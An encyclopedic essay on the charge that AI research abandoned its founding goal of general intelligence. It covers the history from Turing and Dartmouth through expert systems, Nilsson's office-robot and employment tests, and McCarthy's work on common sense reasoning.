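# Narrow AI and Artificial General Intelligence: The Charge That AI Research Abandoned Its Original Goal

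## The original goal and the terms of the dispute

Narrow AI is software that performs well only on the task or small family of tasks it was built for, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that came into use in the 2000s, means a system competent across a wide range of tasks, including ones its builders did not foresee. Between the mid-1990s and about 2010, several founders and leaders of AI research complained that their colleagues had given up on versatile machines and were building specialised programs instead. The best known were John McCarthy, who gave the field its name; Marvin Minsky, who worked with McCarthy on early AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years; and Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor who had earlier worked on the mobile robot Shakey.

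Students could read about the complaint in the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The third edition (2009) lists recent successes and then reports that "some influential founders of AI", naming these four, "have expressed discontent with the progress of AI". According to Russell and Norvig, the critics want less emphasis on "ever-improved versions of applications that are good at a specific task", such as driving a car or playing chess, and a return to the field's roots. The papers they cite run from 1995 (Nilsson) to 2009 (Winston, with Jacob Beal), and they date the critics' first symposium to 2004. The critics called their goal human-level AI, or HLAI, meaning roughly a machine that can do most of the things people do that need intelligence. The textbook combines the four men's complaints in a single paragraph, but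 they did not mean quite the same thing by general intelligence.

The complaint depends first on the historical claim that general intelligence was AI's original goal and that the field abandoned it. It also assumes that specialised work will not add up to general intelligence by itself, and that the goal is worth having. Those who wanted new institutions also had to show that general intelligence needs a research field of its own.

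### The founding statements

McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) says that the English mathematician Alan Turing may have been the first to work on intelligent machines, and cites a lecture he gave in 1947. In that lecture, Turing stressed the importance of a machine that could learn from experience and adapt to the standards of the people around it (FutureLearn, *Alan Turing and imitation*). In a 1948 paper, he sketched a machine that would imitate a whole person, though its brain might be too large to travel with its body. He judged the sensors and motors of the day inadequate and proposed starting with narrower tasks, mainly games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics (Rodney Brooks, *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, 2018).

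Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaces it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a machine would have about a 30 per cent chance of fooling an ordinary interrogator for five minutes. The test bears on generality because the interrogator chooses the subject, so a machine that could talk only about chess would fail when asked about something else.

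The name "artificial intelligence" dates from August 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Nilsson (2010) reprints the core of their proposal in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy and his co-authors conjectured that someone could in principle describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

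Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who became one of the field's founders, went further in 1957. He said that "machines that think, that learn and that create" now existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had been applied to. Russell and Norvig use the first phrase to describe the roots the critics wanted to return to. The second half of the statement is better evidence for the critics, because it is about the range of problems machines would handle. The first half described existing programs, which did very little. Simon also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

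McCarthy's early plan fits the critics' account best. In 1958 McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a hypothetical program that would store general knowledge of the world as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. It might work out, for instance, how to get from a desk at home to the airport. A user would have been able to enable it to do more by telling it new facts, without reprogramming it. McCarthy had not written the program, and Cordell Green, a Stanford graduate student, later implemented only some of the proposals.

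### What the founders worked on

The people who came to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 brought their own projects and did not work together on a general intelligence. The planned two-month study became a six-week workshop, with people coming and going. Rochester's background was in networks of neuron-like elements. Shannon, who left the subject soon after the workshop, wanted to apply information theory to computers and to models of the brain. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers, and Alex Bernstein, also of IBM, was writing one for chess. Ray Solomonoff was interested in automating induction. Allen Newell and Simon brought the most finished work, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic.

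In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) wrote that the major early programs each took one well-defined, difficult task and showed that a machine could do it: proving theorems, playing chess or checkers, symbolic integration, or balancing an assembly line. McCarthy had called for generality early on, but Newell dated the field's shift towards generality and common sense to the mid-1960s and said it was over by 1975, when researchers turned to large practical problems. Newell warned that he was a partisan in some of this history. Still, if his dates are even roughly right, they complicate any talk of a return to an original focus on generality. General competence became a leading concern of day-to-day research about ten years after the field's founding and remained one for about ten years.

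The founders also defined the field more loosely than their hopes for it would suggest. The Dartmouth proposal set the problem of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. That wording doesn't require breadth, so a program that does a single clever thing satisfies it. Simon applied nearly the same standard in *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, a lecture given some thirty years after the Logic Theorist. He counted as artificial intelligence a 1958 program for designing electric motors and a 1960 program that picked stocks and bonds for a trust portfolio. By that standard, a field of specialised programs had not abandoned its original goal.

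The field's name is weaker counter-evidence. Newell and Simon disliked "artificial intelligence" and for years called their work "complex information processing", which sounds less ambitious. But Simon, who preferred that name, also made the boldest forecast of the decade, and in March 1956 the two men had told the Dartmouth organisers that much of their work came under the heading of artificial intelligence. Newell later accepted the term, writing that the name of a science will grow to mean "exactly what its field comes to mean". This counts against the critics, because on that view the intentions of 1956 do not bind later researchers.

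A good reply to much of this is that the founders chose small problems as a means to a larger goal. Newell wrote in 1955 that learning to play good chess was a way to find out what kinds of machine and program "ultracomplicated problems" require. Brooks makes the same point about the blocks world, a simulated tabletop of toy blocks on which researchers tested programs for decades. He wrote in 2018 that results might look narrow, but "general intelligence has always been the goal". This supports the critics' first premise, that the field set out to build general intelligence, but undermines their second, that it abandoned that goal.

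The premise holds for what most of the founders said they wanted, but much less well for their year-to-year work. McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson could justifiably say that the field began with a larger aim, but they could not point to a period when most researchers pursued it directly.

### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw presented at a conference in Paris in 1959, was an early, direct attempt at generality. Its fate helps explain why specialised work became attractive. A user gave the program a starting expression, a target expression and a set of allowed steps, called operators, and it searched for a sequence of steps leading from the first expression to the second.

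The program used what Newell and Simon called means–ends analysis. It compared the current expression with the target, identified a difference, and looked in a table for an operator relevant to that difference. Suppose the start is "R and (if not P then Q)" and the target is "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so the program applies a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and", which gives "(if not P then Q) and R". The connective inside the brackets is still wrong, so it applies another rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then gives the target.

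Often the situation did not yet meet an operator's conditions. The program then treated meeting them as a new problem and started a new copy of itself to solve it. Nilsson illustrates this with a boy, Sammy, who is at home and should be at school. Driving would remove the difference, but the car's battery is dead. A second copy of the program works on the battery problem, finds that calling a mechanic would help, and does so. The first copy then resumes, and Sammy gets to school.

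The program was called "general" because nothing in this loop is specific to logic or cars. But for every new kind of problem, a person had to supply the table listing the differences that might arise and the operators that would reduce them, and so had already decided what mattered in the problem before the program ran. The method also relied on searching through combinations of steps. This worked on puzzles with few objects and few possible moves, but anything larger had too many combinations to search. GPS solved a number of logic problems and puzzles and influenced much later work, but Nilsson judges that it was short-lived, both as a program and as the theory of human problem solving that Newell and Simon also meant it to be.

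### Expert systems and the AI winter

Researchers who wanted programs to solve hard problems concluded that knowledge of a particular subject mattered more than a general method. At Stanford in the late 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg built DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer. A naive version generated and tested every possible structure, which was impractical for molecules of even moderate size. The chemists the team consulted looked instead for familiar patterns of peaks that revealed parts of the molecule, and the team wrote those patterns into the program as rules.

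DENDRAL was the model for the expert system, which Simon defined as any system that performs professional tasks in some domain at an expert level. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections using about 450 rules drawn from interviews with specialists. It performed as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. Companies then adopted expert systems, and by 1986 one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Over the 1980s, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

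Researchers called these programs brittle because they failed on problems outside their area, and sometimes on problems inside it when the answer depended on something nobody had thought to write down. Nilsson repeats a story that McCarthy once told MYCIN about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy, and MYCIN accepted the information. Its builders had not thought of the fact that men do not become pregnant as medical expertise, so they had left it out. The programs lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that lets people handle situations nobody specified in advance.

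Expectations had meanwhile grown far beyond what the programs could do. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of an "AI winter", and it came a few years later. Companies closed, and between 1987 and 1989 the US military research agency DARPA cut its budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme from $47 million to $31 million. In Nilsson's account, many researchers then became less ambitious and were content to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to larger systems. Nilsson was one of the four critics, so this is partly the critics' own version of events. Evidence from outside the group is needed to judge whether it describes the research of the 1990s, with its new funding and its benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

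### Four distinctions

Arguments about the charge go wrong easily because the words come in pairs that sound alike.

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. The General Problem Solver (GPS) could attempt many kinds of puzzle, though it was not strong at any of the hard ones. Range also comes in degrees. McCarthy did not treat intelligence as all-or-nothing, and would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it did well on tasks whose mechanisms people already understood.

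"Strong AI" and "weak AI" are philosophical terms that go back to John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running a program could not be enough for understanding. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, and weak AI is the claim that it can only simulate one. Engineers often use the terms loosely to mean ambitious and limited AI, as Nilsson does when describing the years after the AI winter. A follower of Searle could accept that a machine did every job that people do and still deny that it understood any of them. The philosophical question therefore hardly bears on the complaint of the four critics, which was about what machines could do.

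Human-level AI performs as well as people do, while human-like AI works or behaves the way people do. McCarthy gave the ultimate aim of AI as programs that "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans", and added that many people in particular research areas were "much less ambitious". He saw no need to copy human methods. He thought a machine that passed Turing's imitation game was certainly intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it didn't know enough about people to imitate one. Newell and Simon cared much more about resemblance to human methods. They wrote that their program GPS "maximally confuses" doing what humans do with doing it the way humans do it, and thought both efforts benefited.

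"Specialised" and "applied" are perhaps the easiest terms to confuse, because the expert systems were both. An applied system is one that somebody uses for a practical purpose, and it can be quite general. Companies now sell large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large scale to predict text, for many kinds of work. A specialised system can have no practical use, and chess programs were the standard example. McCarthy accepted chess as a research subject, which a Russian colleague, Alexander Kronrod, had called the fruit fly of AI, but he objected to what happened to the work once competition and commerce took over. He wrote that it was as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them.

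## Nilsson: general competence against specialised programs

Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) is the earliest of the critics' papers that Russell and Norvig cite. Nilsson wrote that AI's main early goal was to invent programs with "the general problem-solving abilities of humans". The emphasis later shifted to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent but only within a particular specialism. He claimed that AI was beginning another transition, which would renew efforts to build programs of general, humanlike competence. These programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

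By using the term "performance program", Nilsson granted that the specialised work was good. MYCIN, which outdid junior doctors, fits the definition. So does PROSPECTOR, an expert system that advised geologists on where to look for minerals. Nilsson had helped to develop PROSPECTOR, so he was criticising a shift that he had taken part in. He had also been president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose magazine published the article.

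### Why researchers left the climb

In *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk from about fifty years after the field began, Nilsson gave reasons for the shift. He compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The early climbers set up camps named after their methods, such as "Neural Nets", "Commonsense" and "Knowledge Engineering". They found the first stretches easy and expected to reach the top soon. Then commentators said that all the early successes had come on limited terrain. They pointed to obstacles higher up, including brittleness and the combinatorial explosion, the growth in possible steps that had stopped the General Problem Solver on larger problems.

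Some climbers gave up around this time and said it was nobler to use their equipment to help people along the routes. Others regrouped and developed new equipment, including statistical methods for learning from data and reasoning under uncertainty. These methods were so useful that more climbers left for "green valleys", where they worked on problems in biology, business and defence that had little to do with the summit.

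On Nilsson's account, some researchers left general intelligence because it was too difficult, and others because they were succeeding with specialised programs. This is less critical of them than McCarthy's remark about fruit fly races, and it makes the drift look like a series of sensible choices. But Nilsson was himself an AI researcher, and he offers a metaphor without figures for how many people left or when.

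Nilsson counted some specialised results as progress towards general competence. His example of a difficult stage already completed was a Volkswagen that had driven itself 132 miles through desert. Russell and Norvig, by contrast, gave driving a car as an example of the work the critics wanted less of. Nilsson seems to have had no objection to driving programs themselves, provided that somebody was still working towards general competence.

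His forecast did badly at first. In *Routes to the Summit* he wrote that the remaining climbers were refocusing on their original goal, though reaching it might take another fifty years or more. In April 2008, thirteen years after he had announced the transition, he was gloomier. His slides for a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, list fields that were using AI's methods, from genomics to business, and add that "little work is being done" towards human-level AI. One slide, headed "Peter Hart's question", plots AI's progress as a person getting younger. It starts with a 40-year-old diagnostician, followed by a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and ends with a ten-year-old human at a date given only as question marks. The joke is that machines had mastered expert skills first and still lacked abilities that any child has.

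The change came later than Nilsson expected. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study of the field, recounts how expert systems easily surpassed general-purpose methods in the 1980s, and places the return to general methods in the 2010s. This supports Nilsson on the direction of the change, but a general method is not the same as general competence, because engineers can use one learning algorithm to produce many programs that each do one thing.

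### Habile systems

Nilsson hoped for general programs that could learn to use specialised programs as tools. He called them habile systems, using a rare English word that means skilful or handy.

In an invented hospital case, a doctor asks a habile system to help with a feverish patient. The system starts with the broad abilities to take instructions, make plans and learn, but it has little knowledge of infections. Someone tells it that MYCIN diagnoses blood infections. The system first has to learn what MYCIN is for, what facts it needs and when its answers are unreliable. It then collects those facts from the patient's records, puts them in the form that MYCIN accepts and runs the program. It checks the answer against the rest of its knowledge. If the records state that a male patient has had amniocentesis, the habile system should detect the mistake, which MYCIN did not. Finally, it stores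 what it learned from the episode, so that the next case takes less instruction.

MYCIN remains just as narrow throughout this story. The general competence lies in choosing the tool, preparing its input and judging its output, all of which people did at the time. In *Smart Tools*, a chapter of *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson describes AI programs that doctors, scientists, engineers and business people used in their everyday work, often as parts of larger systems. A habile system would replace the person using the tool.

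This gives specialised research a place in the larger project. A good chess or medical program is a finished tool for a future general system, so the effort is not wasted. But in Nilsson's view, somebody still has to build the system that uses the tools, and building more tools will not do that. He was less sure of this than the other critics sometimes sounded. In his 2008 slides he listed AI's achievements in game playing, speech recognition, expert judgement and other skills, and asked, without answering, whether some combination of them would "add up to HLAI". The question has since become a practical one, because large language models can now call on calculators, search engines and other software.

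Researchers had already tried to build the general part. In the early 1980s, John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar, a cognitive architecture, or fixed set of mechanisms intended to underlie all of a program's intelligent behaviour. It grew partly out of the General Problem Solver (GPS). Soar treats every task as a search for a sequence of steps from a current state to a desired one. When it can't determine which step to take, it treats that choice as a new problem and works on it first. It then stores the result as a rule so that it doesn't have to solve the same problem again. Its developers wanted it to handle the full range of tasks expected of an intelligent agent, from routine to open-ended. But Nilsson describes Soar as "something like a programming language", in which people program different kinds of task, whereas a habile system would have to learn new tasks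 from instruction and experience.

### The office robot

Nilsson turned this requirement into a concrete challenge in August 1996. Bart Selman of AT&T had asked a conference panel for ambitious problems with a good chance of being solved within five to ten years. The panel's statement, *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (1996), by Selman, Brooks and colleagues, opens with Selman's example of a good challenge, beating the world chess champion. Deep Blue had not yet done so, but it had played a strong match against Garry Kasparov. Selman concluded that efficient brute-force search could beat more sophisticated methods.

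Nilsson asked for a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. It could travel along hallways, enter open offices and ride the lifts. It could carry books and small packages, and communicate through a speech synthesiser, a simple word recogniser and a small keyboard and display. Nilsson assumed that sensors and motors roughly as good as those then available would be sufficient, and asked AI researchers to write the software.

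The robot had to perform any task that a person might "reasonably" expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, or learn to perform it from instruction and training. It also had to work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not require it to climb ladders or wash windows, and he allowed it to make mistakes of common sense so long as it learned from them. He also expected the people giving it tasks to tolerate its poor grasp of language.

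The unforeseen tasks make this a test of generality. If Nilsson had published a list of forty errands, a team could have passed by writing forty routines. He instead let the building's occupants choose the tasks, and they would know only what the robot could sense and carry. They would request some tasks that "its programmers did not happen to anticipate", so the robot would have to plan and to learn new routines that built on simpler ones. Turing's imitation game is similarly broad because the interrogator chooses the questions.

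The one-year condition addresses a different weakness. Nilsson complained of robots that "merely hold together long enough for a quick demo and video-taping session". The 1995 issue of AI Magazine that carried *Eye on the Prize* also had articles on the association's 1994 robot competition and on Dervish, a robot that navigated offices. A contest shows that a robot can find its way on the day, but over a year it would also have to cope with people moving the furniture, changing their routines and thinking of new errands.

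Another panellist, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, also wanted this kind of flexibility. He called for agents that keep learning throughout their lives, using what they already know to learn the next thing. He complained that the learning programs of the day "learn one thing and then get rebooted". Nilsson and Mitchell raised this complaint at one of the field's main conferences, but a panel of invited challenges is weak evidence about what most researchers were doing.

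Nilsson gave no scoring rule for the challenge, and the result depends heavily on how "reasonably" is interpreted. A robot could also pass while falling far short of human-level AI, since it would work in one building, carry small parcels and barely hold a conversation. Nilsson needed a wider test to cover the full range of human abilities.

### The employment test

Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, published in the 25th anniversary issue of AI Magazine. Replacing Turing's test was a theme of the issue. Paul Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005), also in the issue, considered what makes a test good at helping researchers make progress. Nilsson had written about work before. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he asked whether machines that could reason, judge and perceive would cause unemployment.

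The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes emerging technologies, reprinted the central passage of the 2005 article. To pass Nilsson's employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". He sampled 22 occupations from America's Job Bank, an official list of more than 1,500. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, security guard, and marriage and family counsellor. Several of these jobs require physical work, so a program that only exchanged text could not pass.

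Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too hard. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" People do all of those jobs, he argued, so a machine at their level should be able to do them too. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than two others. In one, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house, and in the other, it must enrol at a university and earn a degree. The Foresight Institute noted that the employment test already covers making coffee, which is part of the occupation "maid and housekeeping cleaner".

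Nilsson's employment test differs from Turing's mainly in testing useful work instead of conversation. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls both tests pragmatic because each compares a machine with people and looks at results, but distinguishes Nilsson's because the machine does not have to pass for human. This avoids a common criticism of Turing's test, that it rewards deception. Nilsson's test still takes human abilities as the standard, an aim Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had objected to ten years before his proposal.

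On how to pass the test, Nilsson returned to his complaint of 1995. He rejected writing a special-purpose system for each job and argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes this passage and adopts it as its own goal. Nilsson recommended starting with a system whose built-in abilities were "minimal, although extensive". These had to include the ability to improve through learning. The phrase seems to mean that the starting set would be small compared with everything the system would later learn, but still a lot to build.

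Nilsson acknowledged that others had made similar proposals, and his 2008 slides list three. The oldest is Turing's idea of writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. IBM's question-answering system Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could not be educated in this way. Adams and colleagues wrote that moving its technology to insurance or call centres would take substantial reprogramming, and compared this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task.

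### What counts as a job

The employment test gives a percentage that depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. In a hypothetical town with ten occupations and 100 workers, suppose machines can do six occupations that employ 20 people in total. The score is 60 per cent by occupation and 20 per cent by worker. If machines could do the other four occupations instead, the scores would be 40 and 80 per cent. Nilsson drew his sample from a list of job classifications, which suggests that he meant to count occupations, but "the fraction of these jobs" can be read either way.

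Now suppose that machines can do 90 per cent of the work in each of the ten occupations, and that the last tenth always needs a person. Machines can't do any whole job, so the score is zero on both counts. Yet if the town wanted no more work done than before, the human share would take only ten people's labour. A test that gives no credit for part of a job could stay at zero for years and then jump to 100 per cent once machines could do the last tenth.

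AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when this would be true of any occupation, a question the paper describes as logically similar. When the survey was repeated in 2023, the combined forecasts gave an even chance of reaching this point for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Occupations are made of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify by logic and probably reflects how differently people think about tasks and jobs. These forecasts are now old and are useful here only as a warning about wording. Present-day tests that grade AI on real professional work involve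 the same choice between tasks and occupations.

It is also unclear how many jobs are enough. Nilsson's article treats progress as a matter of degree, which fits his later remark, in the preface to his history of AI, that intelligence lies along several continua with no sharp breaks. When an interviewer later asked him to forecast human-level AI, he instead forecast when AI could do around 80 per cent of jobs at least as well as people, and gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2050. The 80 per cent threshold is reasonable but arbitrary.

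A deeper difficulty is that machines seldom take over jobs in the form people did them. In an OECD chapter on using human tests to measure AI, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did. Self-service checkouts are an example. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2024) treats them as a case of companies moving employees' work to customers. A shop may then need fewer cashiers, even though no machine can do a cashier's job.

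Casilli also describes people who label images or check data for AI companies in tasks that take seconds or minutes, often for very little or no pay. Someone who counted only recognised occupations could credit a machine with a job that still depended partly on these workers. Counting vanished jobs or listing job titles therefore can't replace checking what a machine can do.

### Would a thousand narrow programs pass?

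Suppose that a thousand teams each write a program for a different occupation, and that every program does its job acceptably. Together, the programs would get a perfect score on the employment test. Nilsson's wording allows this, because he asked whether "AI programs", in the plural, could perform the jobs. He recommended a single educable system as a way to reach the goal, but the scoring does not require one.

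A single person, however, does badly on the literal test. A paralegal who could also work as a proofreader and a receptionist would cover three of the roughly 1,500 occupations in America's Job Bank, or 0.2 per cent. People count as generally intelligent because they could learn many of the others. A collection of specialised programs that cannot learn anything therefore gets a top score, while a person scores close to zero, even though Nilsson took people as his standard.

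If 50 new occupations are added to the thousand, the collection's score falls to about 95 per cent and stays there until programmers write 50 more programs. An educable system that had learned the first thousand jobs would also drop to about 95 per cent, but people could then teach it the rest. With the collection, the general intelligence belongs to the programmers, who study each new job and decide what matters in it, as people had done for GPS.

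Nilsson had already set a condition that would repair the test when he required his office robot to handle tasks its programmers had not anticipated, without being reprogrammed. Adams and colleagues put a similar rule first in their list of requirements for general systems. Applied to employment, the rule would mean that testers hold back some occupations, teach them to the system roughly as an employer trains a new worker, and score it only on those. Foresight Institute's *AI: How Close Are We?* came close to this reading of what it called the "Nilsson Test". It judged that programmers were not far from being able to program the specific skills a typical person could learn, and that the crux was thinking and learning.

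One can defend the original test by denying that the thousand narrow programs could exist. A receptionist may face a visitor who faints, a double-booked room or a caller who refuses to give a name, and nobody can list every such event in advance. If most jobs are like this, any program that did one of them acceptably would already need a good deal of general competence, and a high score would be evidence of that competence after all. This is plausible for a home health aide or a marriage counsellor, but much less so for a hand packer on a fixed production line, because far more of the packer's job can be specified before the work begins.

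## McCarthy: problems whose relevant facts are not fixed in advance

McCarthy thought the AI programs of his day differed from human-level AI much as the hand packer's job differs from the receptionist's. He made this argument in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, which he wrote in the 1990s and published in 2007.

McCarthy wrote that progress had been slow and that there was pressure to exploit what researchers had already discovered. This had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI". Some of these redefinitions ruled out the original goal, because they left people to do part of what a human-level program would have to do itself. McCarthy added in the abstract of a lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, that taking these redefinitions seriously held back progress, especially by students.

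McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983) had already shown how much MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, depended on people. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera first. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's builders had given it a vocabulary of bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, so it could not represent death, doctors or hospitals. People therefore had to choose what the program could represent before it ran, and judge its advice afterwards. McCarthy still considered MYCIN useful, and cited it and chess programs as examples of the many useful things that could be done without common sense.

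### Two informatic situations

McCarthy's phrase "informatic situation" refers to the information a reasoner has and to any limits on what else could matter. In a bounded informatic situation, a person has decided which phenomena count before building the theory or program. For example, astronomers who calculate a comet's path from Newton's law of gravity may leave out the gas escaping from the comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. To include those effects later, they have to make a new theory. In *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000), McCarthy gave MYCIN and the blocks world as examples from AI. In the blocks world, a block's position is just which place or other block it is on, although a real block might also be tilted or hang over an edge.

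In a common sense informatic situation, the known facts are incomplete and there is no limit set in advance on which facts may be relevant. The reasoner may not know what kinds of phenomena to consider, and cannot fully determine the consequences of its actions. McCarthy thought people are generally in this situation, and that the key to human-level AI was making systems that succeed in it.

A problem can involve uncertainty and still be bounded. A program may forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, but its problem is bounded if its designers have listed the possible outcomes. McCarthy made this point about probability and fuzzy logic. The statistical methods that Nilsson counted among the field's new tools therefore did not by themselves resolve McCarthy's complaint.

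McCarthy accepted bounded theories, since nobody can think about everything at once. Someone who wants to know how far a stone falls in two seconds sensibly ignores most of the world and uses one formula. But he wanted the machine itself to choose or construct the bounded theory and connect it to what it could sense and do. In the General Problem Solver, a person had done this by writing the table of differences and operators.

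### The barometer

McCarthy's best example came from an article in the *American Journal of Physics* about marking an exam question that asked how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected answer is to measure the air pressure at the bottom and the top. Pressure falls with height because there is less air overhead, so the difference between the readings gives the weight of a column of air as tall as the building. Mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air near the ground, so if the mercury stands 4 millimetres lower on the roof than in the street, the building is about 44 metres tall.

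McCarthy listed six other answers. A student could drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall. The distance is ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, so a fall of three seconds also gives about 44 metres. The student could compare the barometer's shadow with the building's, climb down the building on a rope using the barometer as a measuring rod, or lower it on a string and measure the string. The last two answers were to offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for information about the height, and to ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

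Suppose a programmer starts to list the facts a program would need to mark these answers. The expected answer requires facts about air pressure. The others depend on how objects fall, how long shadows are, what janitors know and might accept as payment, and how high a storey usually is. The programmer would probably think of some of these only after reading the answer that used them. The next student might swing the barometer as a pendulum or look for the architect's plans, and a person would again have to decide what to add to the list.

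Using the formula for falling bodies also requires knowing that buildings have roofs, that people can usually get onto them, and that an object dropped from the edge will probably reach the ground without hitting anything. McCarthy concluded that the physics in all these answers is embedded in common sense knowledge.

Even a program that had every relevant fact would need a way to pick out the ones that matter to a given problem. The Cyc project set out to build a large base of common sense knowledge, which McCarthy described in 2007 as "large but spotty". If the gaps were filled, a program with ten million facts would still have to find the few that bear on bribing a janitor. The student, by contrast, has to rule out such solutions, and is supposed to infer from the physics course that the examiner wants the barometer used in the conventional way. McCarthy expected that relevance would be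 difficult to formalise usefully.

### What McCarthy thought a machine would need

In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Everyday reasoning lacks it and is therefore called nonmonotonic. McCarthy gave an example in 1983. Someone who knows that McCarthy has a car may conclude that it's a good idea to ask him for a ride. If they then learn that the car is at the repair shop, they drop the conclusion, even though the news contradicts nothing they knew before. They return to it when they hear that the car will be ready in half an hour.

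Circumscription, McCarthy's method for nonmonotonic reasoning, in effect assumes as few exceptions as the known facts allow. Suppose a program has the rule that a bird can fly unless it is abnormal, and knows only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing it knows makes Tweety abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety can fly. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal in this respect, the program withdraws the conclusion, even though the original rule is unchanged. A similar assumption turns an open problem into a bounded one. A student who uses the pressure formula has assumed that nothing else matters, and should reconsider on learning that the barometer is broken.

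The machine would also have to use approximate concepts, which have no exact definition. For many rocks, there is no fact about whether they are part of Mount Everest, but it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed the mountain in 1953. McCarthy's other example was the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, but it is unclear whether a chicken is better off living in comfort until slaughter or escaping and risking starvation and foxes. He thought looking for a precise definition in such cases was a waste of time, and a program would have to draw sound conclusions without one.

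McCarthy also required reasoning about context. In slides dated March 2004, he gave the example of the name Holmes, which means a judge in American legal history and a poet in American literary history. To express that the poet was the judge's father, a program has to step outside both contexts and relate them. The barometer question also changes when it moves from a physics exam to a building site, where the janitor's answer may be the best one.

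The last requirement is elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact or a changed circumstance without starting again. McCarthy tested it on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries. A standard program describes each state with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so it starts at 331 and must reach 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a student can easily write a program that searches them and finds the solution, which takes eleven crossings.

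McCarthy's *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003) lists about twenty variations. In one, each bank has an oar. One person can row across with a single oar, but two people need both. Someone given this version can send a cannibal over to fetch the second oar and then use the original solution, for a total of thirteen crossings. The three-number program cannot represent an oar, so somebody must redesign its states and its rules for moving between them, which McCarthy called "brain surgery". He wanted a program that would accept the change as an extra sentence, as people do, and use the facts about boats it already had.

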